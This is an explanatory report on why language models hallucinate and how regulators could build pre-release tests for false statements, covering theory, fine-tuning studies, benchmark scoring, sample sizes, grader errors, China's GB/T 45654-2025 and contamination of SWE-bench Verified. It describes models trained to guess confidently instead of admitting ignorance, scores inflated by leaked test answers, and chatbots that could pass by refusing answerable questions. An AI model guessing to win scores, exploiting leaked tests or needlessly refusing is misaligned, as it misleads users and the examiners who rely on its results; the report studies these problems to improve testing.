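Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from their title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reject that claim because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

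The bound allows such a program but implies that it is miscalibrated. People seldom write "I don't know" after mentioning someone's birthday, so a base model seldom does either. In the example above, a model that said it about everyone missing from its data would depart from the training text on about a fifth of the questions, and a δ that large reduces the bound to zero. Although this model is miscalibrated in this sense, it is more trustworthy than the calibrated one. Post-training can make a model miscalibrated in this way, so the bound does not apply to a finished chatbot unless someone has checked its calibration.

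Other researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues (2024), whose view Kalai and colleagues dispute, reason from problems that no computer program can solve. Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion without assuming that the model is calibrated. Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) prove, for broad classes of languages, that a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones.

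These results are compatible with the question-and-answer program, which avoids errors by leaving out nearly everything. They also give little indication of how often a useful model will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala note that almost any language model gives every string of words some tiny probability, so it will hallucinate eventually. How often a model hallucinates matters more to a regulator than whether the rate is exactly zero.

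Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement that is not in its training data. Under assumptions similar to Kalai and Vempala's, a model that innovates at all almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. If 10% of a model's output is new and unseen statements outnumber facts by a thousand to one, their formula gives a 90% chance that at least 9.9% of the output is false.

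The figure is so high because the theory assumes that nothing in the data indicates which unseen statements are true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can produce endless new true statements. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucinations without stopping innovation.

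### When the data contain every answer

Abstaining works only if a model can identify which questions it can answer correctly, and this is difficult even for facts in its training data.

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models from scratch on facts from a Google database. Each fact had three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and the name of a song. They gave a model the first two parts and counted any answer that did not match the database as a hallucination. Because they knew exactly what each model was trained on, they could rule out false or missing data as the cause of an error.

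Even when trained on the smallest dataset, which had more than six million facts, the largest and longest-trained models got about 5% of answers wrong on facts they had seen. To reach that rate, a model had to be about ten times larger than it would be under the usual rules for efficient training. It also had to see each fact at least 20 times, whereas developers typically went through their data once or a few times. Every model got at least half of the answers wrong on facts that were not in the training data.

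For a given model size and length of training, models hallucinated more when their dataset of accurate facts was ten times larger, because they had more to memorise. Ordinary text causes less of this problem because it repeats many facts in different words.

When the model always chose its most probable answer instead of picking at random among likely ones, the 5% fell to about 1.5%. But the model then gave fewer of the right answers to the many questions that had several, such as which tracks are on an album.

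Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. They consider a program that has seen every fact, with no errors, and only has to judge whether a given statement is one of them. The program can store only limited information about each fact. They prove that, when facts are rare among plausible statements, the memory needed per fact depends on how much the program's confidence scores for facts differ from its scores for falsehoods, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

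Under this result, a program that must recognise every fact but may wrongly accept a share ε of falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1% and about 10 bits for 0.1%. Each halving of the error rate requires one more bit per fact. Even at 1%, the program would accept an average of between three and four of the 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, along with the right one.

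Guo and Li show that when a program is short of memory, its best strategy under the usual training objective is to be confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods, rather than to forget some facts or be moderately unsure of everything. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

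A developer can make a model answer only when its confidence is very high, but this has a serious drawback, because the model will also refuse some questions it could have answered correctly. Today's models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that only part of this capacity is available for arbitrary facts, because grammar and reasoning also use it. Kalai and Vempala suggested that limited memory might also explain some of the invented article titles. A model that can look facts up in a database does not face this limit, so for many products an accurate database would reduce false statements more than cleaner training data would.

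### True examples that encourage guessing

Post-training can also cause hallucinations even when every example in it is correct. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database. Before fine-tuning, they asked the base model each question many times, with varied prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then made equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

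The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at answering other questions. After long training on unknown facts alone, it answered 25.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for a model trained on facts that the base model sometimes got right. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, the two models scored 55.8% and 97.5%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce answers that were not based on what it already knew.

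*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that suggests a possible mechanism. Models that had just learned new facts assigned higher probability to the names in the new answers, even in unrelated contexts.

Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early, before the model has learned many of the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table shows the results after long training on a set in which half the facts were unknown.

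| Share of all test questions | Original answers | "I don't know" for unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| Answered wrongly | 61.2% | 21.2% |
| Not answered | 0% | 44.4% |

The change removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about one in nine of the right ones. But the original training answers were all true, so an auditor checking them against Wikidata would have found no errors.

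The study used only one model and short factual questions, so its exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. But Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 took such findings into account by choosing post-training examples that matched what the model had already learned.

### What an auditor could measure besides truth

These findings suggest some measurements that might predict hallucinations better than a count of false sentences in the data.

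An auditor could choose a kind of fact that users will ask about, such as the dates of court rulings, and draw 4,000 random mentions of such facts from the training data. The auditor would then search the rest of the data for other mentions of each fact. The share with no other mention estimates the singleton rate. If it were 20%, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. The search has to cover the entire dataset, because almost every fact would appear to be a singleton within a small sample.

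The hardest part of measuring the singleton rate is recognising the same fact in different words. One page might give a birthday as "4 March 1961" and another as "3/4/61", while a newspaper from 5 March 2021 reports that the person turned 60 yesterday. A search for exact words would miss some of these and overestimate the rate. A looser search might underestimate the rate by merging two people with similar names, as Bing did with Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle. Kalai and Vempala's theory avoids the problem by treating facts as meanings and assuming each document contains at most one. An auditor could use a language model to match statements, but people would have to check a sample of the matches.

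How often a statement appears in the training data does not show whether it is true, since a popular myth may appear thousands of times. Recurrence would also make a poor legal threshold, because a developer could lower the singleton rate by copying every document without making the model more reliable. In experiments with simple models, Miao and Kearns repeated a growing share of the statements, and the benefit disappeared once they had repeated them all. A developer could also lower the rate by deleting rare facts, which would leave the model with less information.

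A low singleton rate may also limit a model's ability to make discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more discoveries. The researchers attribute both discoveries and hallucinations to the probability a model gives to statements it has not seen. If half of the plausible new candidates are true, a model will produce about one hallucination for every discovery among them. A threshold that makes sense for a medical chatbot could therefore harm a tool for finding new materials, whose users test its suggestions anyway.

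The singleton rate applies to questions distributed as they are in the training data, but users may ask a quite different mix. Good coverage of diabetes does little to help people who ask a medical chatbot about a rare disease. Besides counting pages by subject, an auditor could sample real or expected questions and count how many separate sources in the data answer each one. These counts would not predict the finished product's error rate, but they would show testers where to concentrate their questions.

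An auditor could check whether post-training examples reward guessing. Gekhman and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its training examples gave to unfamiliar questions. The auditor could therefore find the examples whose answers the base model does not know, and count how many answer confidently and how many answer "I don't know". Automatic scoring and human ratings need equal checking, because either can favour a guess.

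This check requires the base model as well as the data, because an example that is familiar to one model may be new to another. It also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times for each example, or more than 15 million times. A random sample of 1,000 examples would need only 170,000 runs and give a good estimate of the share of examples that are new to the model. The method works for short answers that a program can compare with the right one, but the researchers say it would need adapting for longer text.

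An auditor who can see the base model's probabilities can estimate δ, which measures how calibrated the model is, by comparing a sample of training text with a sample of the model's output. The estimate shows whether the bound applies to that model. Das and Srivastava propose also measuring the innovation rate, the share of output that is new, which is easy for anyone with access to the training data. In their test of simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, this rate closely tracked the share of output that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models, which can express a true statement in words that appear nowhere in their data.

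## What a pre-release test for false statements would involve

An audit of the training data can suggest where a model is likely to make things up, but only a test of the finished product can measure how often it does. No law yet requires such a test with a pass mark for false statements, but researchers and testing companies already carry out most of the parts, so a regulator could assemble one from existing methods. Its examiners would define the product's use, draw the questions, fix the settings, run the trials, grade the answers and compare the result with a threshold. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the release, and repeat the test after updates.

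### Defining the use and drawing the questions

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that helps journalists with court cases. The examiners first write down who will use it, what those people will ask for and which errors count. Journalists might want the date of a ruling, an answer from a document they have pasted in, or a long summary of a case. Some will paste in a link that the chatbot can't open, as Riehl did.

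The test requests should resemble real ones as closely as possible. Records of a trial with a few hundred journalists would be a good source, and lawyers could add requests that are rare but risky. An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on one type of request. Suppose 95% of requests concern pasted documents, and the chatbot errs on 0.5% of those. The other 5% concern links it cannot read, and it invents the contents of 30% of those. Its overall error rate is about 2%. The examiners can include extra requests about unreadable links and report the error rate for those separately, while still giving them their true 5% weight in the overall figure.

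For each question, someone has to write down the acceptable answers, the source that supports them and the date they were true. If two experts do this separately, they will catch many ambiguous questions. The examiners also keep the questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train the model on them.

### Fixing the settings and running the trials

A chatbot's error rate depends on more than its model. The examiners need to record the developer's hidden instructions, the search tool, the filters, how long the model may reason before it answers, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in its choice of words. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends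 another value. Uniform settings make comparisons between models fairer, but in a release test the examiners should use the settings that customers will get.

It is sometimes unclear which model is answering. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the questions in its main test of factual knowledge. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Customers receive the older model's answers, so a release test should include them.

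The examiners should record all these choices before they see any results. In September 2026, OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the page and found that one score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, was 87.8% at first, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI said it was normal for scores to change between a draft and the final version. There may have been good reasons for each change, but a regulator can't base a decision on scores that change this much unless it knows what changed in the testing or reporting.

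A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. If it invents an answer to a certain question one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of revealing this, and ten attempts have a 65% chance. Repeats are less useful for measuring the overall error rate. With a budget of 3,000 attempts, examiners usually get a more precise estimate by asking 3,000 questions once each than by asking 300 questions ten times each, because 300 questions cover fewer situations.

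An attempt can be longer than one message, because some failures, like the one Riehl encountered, appear only when the user persists. For the court chatbot, the examiners could define an attempt as a conversation in which the user enters the link three times, and count it as a failure if any reply describes the document.

### Short factual questions and current scores

Questions with short answers, such as the date of a ruling, are the easiest to grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, which Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool and gets one attempt at each question. An AI grader marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the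 percentage incorrect, so a model neither gains nor loses by declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The model must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and the other 9% partially or not at all. The table compares it with three other models. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones. Gemini's are limits rather than exact values, because Artificial Analysis lists only the top three shares of correct answers and Gemini's is lower.

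| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 77% or less | Under 5% | Over 20% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |

The last column gives the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it would have done better to decline. The rate can mislead because it leaves out correct answers. A model with 99 correct answers and one wrong one would have a rate of 100%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, on *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the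 test.

Fable 5.2's error rate is 12% of all questions, about 13% of the questions it attempted, and 57% by Artificial Analysis' definition. If a law capped the "hallucination rate" at 20% without specifying the denominator, nobody could tell whether this model complied. The examiners should report the correct, wrong and unanswered shares together, since anyone can calculate the other rates from them.

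Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Version 1.1 is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 probably understates the progress. The 12% figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, because many of their questions are easier and many products can search the web.

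Developers can also run the test before release. Artificial Analysis (2026) helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before the model came out, and found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions. It gave more correct answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, so its net score was the same.

### Supplied documents

When a journalist pastes in a complaint and asks about it, the examiners can check the answer for statements that the complaint contradicts or doesn't support.

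GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, including tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

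A model can fail a task by leaving something out, so these low scores do not mean that two thirds of the answers were hallucinations. The average task has about 13 criteria. If success on each were independent, a model that met 92% of them would complete only about a third of the tasks.

GDP.pdf can also miss hallucinations. The AI grader receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document, so it cannot detect an invented clause that no criterion mentions. Artificial Analysis fixed this problem in another benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 legal tasks. Since version 1.1, graders have also compared the finished work with the source documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. This rule suits the court chatbot well, although the examiners would have to define "material".

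### Long answers and questions with no answer

A long summary can be mostly right and still contain a damaging falsehood. Examiners therefore check each factual claim against the court file or another reliable source and mark it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. They need the third mark because the source they consulted may omit a true claim.

The examiners then have to choose whether to count false claims or answers that contain them. Suppose the average summary has 40 claims and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false. About 2% of the claims would be false, but about 55% of the summaries would contain at least one. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues treat any answer with a falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that counting the falsehoods would be natural for open-ended answers. A regulator could require both figures. It should also require the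 number of correct claims per answer, because a chatbot could otherwise improve its score by writing less.

Other questions can't be answered as asked. Examiners can enter a link that the chatbot can't open, ask about a court case that doesn't exist, or ask why a judge resigned when the judge is still in office. The chatbot passes if it says that it can't open the link, says that it can't find the case, or disagrees that the judge resigned. Examiners must check that the invented case name doesn't belong to a real case.

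A chatbot that refused everything would get full marks on these questions, so each one needs to be paired with one that can be answered. For every broken link, the examiners could include a working one, and for every invented case, an equally obscure real one. They would then report how often the chatbot invents answers to the unanswerable questions and how often it needlessly refuses the answerable ones.

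### How scoring can discourage guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were marked this way. They argue that developers who aim for high scores on such benchmarks teach their models to guess, and that adding a few special hallucination tests will not outweigh this incentive. The same incentive exists for a product with a search tool when its search finds nothing useful.

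One proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

The penalty for a wrong answer makes the break-even point equal to the target, *t*. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. Kalai and colleagues' paper gives it as 2, a misprint. With a penalty of 2, a model would gain on average by giving any answer with more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

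The table shows how the choice of scoring affects the results of two models given the same 100 questions. The second model guesses on all 35 questions that the first one declines, and gets eight of them right.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 35 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong score | 60 | 68 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | 60 − 3 × 5 = 45 | 68 − 3 × 32 = −28 |

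AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.5. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score about 43. With a penalty of three points, they would score about −1 and −4 respectively, so the older model would be slightly ahead. This is only an illustration, because both models might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated the higher penalty.

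Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect an error's likely harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark, which has to serve many uses. Setting such a penalty is more practical for a regulator that has already defined one use. The risk of a wrong drug dose could justify a target of 0.99, at which one error cancels out 99 correct answers, while a quiz app might need only 0.5.

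Examiners can also ask the same questions at several confidence targets. As the target rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a model should decline more questions, and at 0.9 fewer than one in ten of its remaining answers should be wrong. If the answers barely change, the model isn't following the instruction. Ordinary users won't type a confidence target, so unless the developer builds one into the product's own instructions, this test measures what the model can do rather than what customers will get.

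### How many questions a threshold needs

To show that an error rate is below 1%, examiners need to ask enough questions that getting no errors would be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 299 independent questions is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. About 300 questions without an error therefore support "below 1%" with 95% confidence. To support "below 1 in 10,000" with the same confidence, examiners need about 30,000 questions without an error.

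Examiners need more questions if they find errors:

| Errors found | Questions needed for "below 1%" | Questions needed for "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | 773 | About 77,500 |

The examiners have to choose a row before they start. If they ask 299 questions and add 174 more to reach the second row whenever they find exactly one error, a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing at either stage, not 5%.

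Small tests also often fail good products. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half what the rule allows, has only a 22% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. With 3,000 questions, the examiners could allow up to 20 errors. The same chatbot would then pass about 92% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

The cost of testing depends on the kind of question. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,000 difficult academic questions, or roughly a dollar per question. At that price, 30,000 questions would cost about $30,000, which is little for a leading developer. But checking the answers by hand would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. A program can generate 30,000 unreadable links and check most of the replies, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 is feasible for that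 failure, but much less feasible for legal summaries.

### Error bars and related questions

Every measured rate should come with a margin of error. For Fable 5.2's 12% on 3,000 questions, the 95% margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way. A product should pass only if its rate plus the margin is below the limit. Examiners can detect smaller differences between two versions of a product by testing both on the same questions, because neither version then has a harder set.

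This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the examiners write ten questions about each of 300 court files. A chatbot that misreads a file may get several questions about it wrong, so the 3,000 questions provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per file and ρ measures how similar the results within a file are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, and the 3,000 questions provide about as much information as 810 independent ones.

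Repeated attempts at the same task can also make a score look more precise than it is. Artificial Analysis runs each GDP.pdf task five times, for 500 attempts in total. If these were independent, the margin of error on GPT-6 Astra's 33.2% would be about 4 percentage points. If the model always got the same result on the same task, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 9 points, which is more than the model's lead over Fable 5.1.

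### Mistakes by graders and in answer keys

AI graders make large tests affordable, but they sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, as Kalai and colleagues point out. They can also reject a correct answer because of its wording, which matters most when real errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is 1%, and the grader rejects 1% of correct answers and misses 5% of wrong ones. The measured error rate will be about 1.9%.

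People should therefore review every answer that the grader marks wrong and a random sample of those it marks correct. If they review only the first group, they will find correct answers that were marked wrong but not the errors that the grader missed. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three AI graders for some benchmarks, partly to reduce graders' bias towards models from their own family. A panel helps less when all three graders make the same mistake.

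The answer key may be wrong too. Artificial Analysis had to update AA-Omniscience questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 49 of 50 difficult calculations right, but the key is wrong on three of those 49. An examiner who relied on the key would count four errors instead of one and report an error rate of 8% instead of 2%.

Standard reference works also contain mistakes. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google's benchmark uses Wikipedia as the reference for questions about a model's own knowledge. Semnani and colleagues found that at least 3.3% of the Wikipedia facts they sampled contradicted other facts in Wikipedia. If 3% of an answer key is wrong, a chatbot that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on 3% of them and fail a test that allows only 1% false answers.

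Developers therefore need a way to dispute a mark. The experts who settle the dispute should see the chatbot's answer and the answer key's without knowing which is which. They should also recheck some questions on which the two agreed, because the developer has no reason to dispute a mark when both are wrong.

### Deciding on release and testing again

The regulator needs limits on both errors and refusals. For the court chatbot, it might require an error rate below 1% for each kind of request, with 95% confidence, and correct answers to at least 90% of answerable questions. Without the second limit, the developer could pass by making the chatbot refuse most requests.

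The regulator need not ban a chatbot that fails the test. If the chatbot fails only on links it cannot read, the developer could block links and release the rest. But the regulator should use new questions for each test and limit the number of official attempts, because each attempt gives a bad product another chance to pass by luck.

A new model, search tool or set of hidden instructions can change the error rate, so examiners should retest the product after each such change. They can run some of the old questions on both versions to see what has changed, and add new questions in case the developer has tuned the product to the old ones.

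Later results are comparable with earlier ones only if the test stays the same. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model scores, warns that scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis' index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The graders can change too. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the AstaBench tests of scientific work, had to replace two of its AI graders because their developers had retired them. Examiners should keep the old answers so they can run a new grader on them and check whether it is stricter than the old one.

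### The output tests in China's standard

China's GB/T 45654-2025 already includes tests of model output with numerical pass marks. According to CSET's translation, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 safety risks on the standard's list, and updates it every month. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions for people to grade and at least 1,000 for automated grading. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of these risks. The test applies to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so it doesn't measure how well a product's filters work.

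Few of the questions concern accuracy. The bank must include at least 20 about grossly inaccurate content, which counts as a risk only for services such as medical information. If the bank has 2,000 questions and only 20 cover this risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, so a medical chatbot could get all ten badly wrong and lose only about one percentage point.

The standard also tests whether a model refuses too few or too many questions. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set covers subjects such as Chinese history, geography and culture, as well as health, age and gender. A regulator could use the same design with questions that have an answer and questions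 that don't.

As it stands, this test could penalise honesty. The standard requires the model to answer every question that is not clearly extreme or an attempt to elicit prohibited content, but it does not define a refusal. If an assessor counts "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that admits ignorance on 6% of the questions it should answer will fail, while one that invents the answers will pass.

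Under a separate accuracy requirement in the standard, companies must take technical measures to reduce errors and bring the output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The assessor reads the technical documents to confirm that such measures exist. A company can satisfy the requirement by adding a search tool and describing it in those documents, even if the tool doesn't reduce wrong answers.

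## Why a model can pass the test and still mislead users

Suppose the chatbot for court cases passes its release test, with an error rate below 1% on each kind of request. A journalist can rely on that result when trusting the chatbot's next answer only if the journalist's question resembles the ones the examiners asked, the model did not learn the examiners' questions in training, the chatbot answers consistently, and it is still the product the examiners tested.

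### Questions that resemble real use

In 2023, several suppliers of legal research software told lawyers that their AI products had overcome hallucinations. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. They based this claim on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model, so the model does not have to answer from memory.

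In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) ran the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, fixing their plan before they saw any results. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

Those rates are out of date because the products and models have changed, but the suppliers' wording still shows how a narrow test can mislead. A guarantee about citations could be literally true if every case cited in an answer exists, even if the court in one of them ruled the opposite of what the answer says. Lawyers need to know what the court decided, so a test that only checks whether the cited cases exist would not reflect how lawyers use the product.

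In a similar example from 2024, experts rated AI models' answers to questions that voters might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful. Anthropic's Claude described the allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue" but did not mention that several official reviews had upheld the result. The answer contains no invented date or document, so an examiner looking only for hallucinations might well pass it.

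Accuracy has improved since then, but omissions remain a problem. States United's *AI and Elections*, an American study published before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters. A voter who is told the correct closing time for the polling station, but not which ID to bring, may still be unable to vote. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examines gaps between languages as well as accuracy and sourcing. Testing a model only in English would give a Spanish-speaking voter little assurance.

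Examiners can draw their questions from real use and list what a complete answer must include. After release, they should check how many requests fall outside the kinds they tested. If the court chatbot errs on 0.5% of the tested kinds and 10% of everything else, and 15% of real requests are something else, its overall error rate is about 1.9%. Even though the test result was accurate, the error rate in real use is nearly four times as high.

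### Questions the model has not seen

Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, can happen even when no one intends to cheat, because developers collect text from the same public websites where researchers publish their tests.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI published in August 2024. Developers across the industry came to quote their scores on it when they released a model. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to stop too.

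The test has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in one of 12 public software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers fixed the problem. It must write its own fix, which a program then tests with hidden checks. But the original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on those projects.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting was added in version 4.1 of the software.

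OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task, across 15 turns, to see what they could reproduce. All three had seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash gave verbatim details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word.

The test had a second fault, which lowered scores instead of raising them. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One set of checks rejected correct fixes unless they used a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

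About 82 of the 500 tasks have these flaws. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. A score above that could be better evidence of leaked answers than of skill, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on the test, now carries the label "Flawed".

A leak affects a factual test slightly differently, because a model that has learned the date of a ruling from a leaked answer key does know that date. But the examiners want to use its answer to estimate how it will do on thousands of other rulings, and the leaked key doesn't help it with those. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of new questions wrong, but 60% of the examiners' questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its measured error rate is 0.8%, so it passes a test with a limit of 1%.

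The best remedy is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this but notes that it takes a lot of resources. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise. They released 112 of their benchmark's 544 questions to show others what it involves, and kept the rest private. Models rank in almost the same order on the public questions as on the full benchmark.

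Outsiders cannot find mistakes in test questions that are kept private. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each task, and every task had already passed an earlier review by three. When OpenAI gave up on that benchmark, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A regulator with a secret question bank would therefore need independent reviewers bound to confidentiality.

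Questions also become less secret each time they are used, because examiners usually have to send them to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but replacing them is safer. Examiners can look for leaks by mixing old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If a chatbot gets 1% of the old questions wrong and 3% of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

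### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* measures how consistently models give the right answer on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each of its 136 groups of questions has an original and three variants, which call for the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

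Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times, then calculated how likely each model was to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if every try had the same independent chance |
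|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try rate multiplied by itself 16 times. The models did much better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. All 18 models together got 78 of 108 tries at that version wrong, but only 11 of 324 tries at the other three. An examiner who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do this kind of puzzle.

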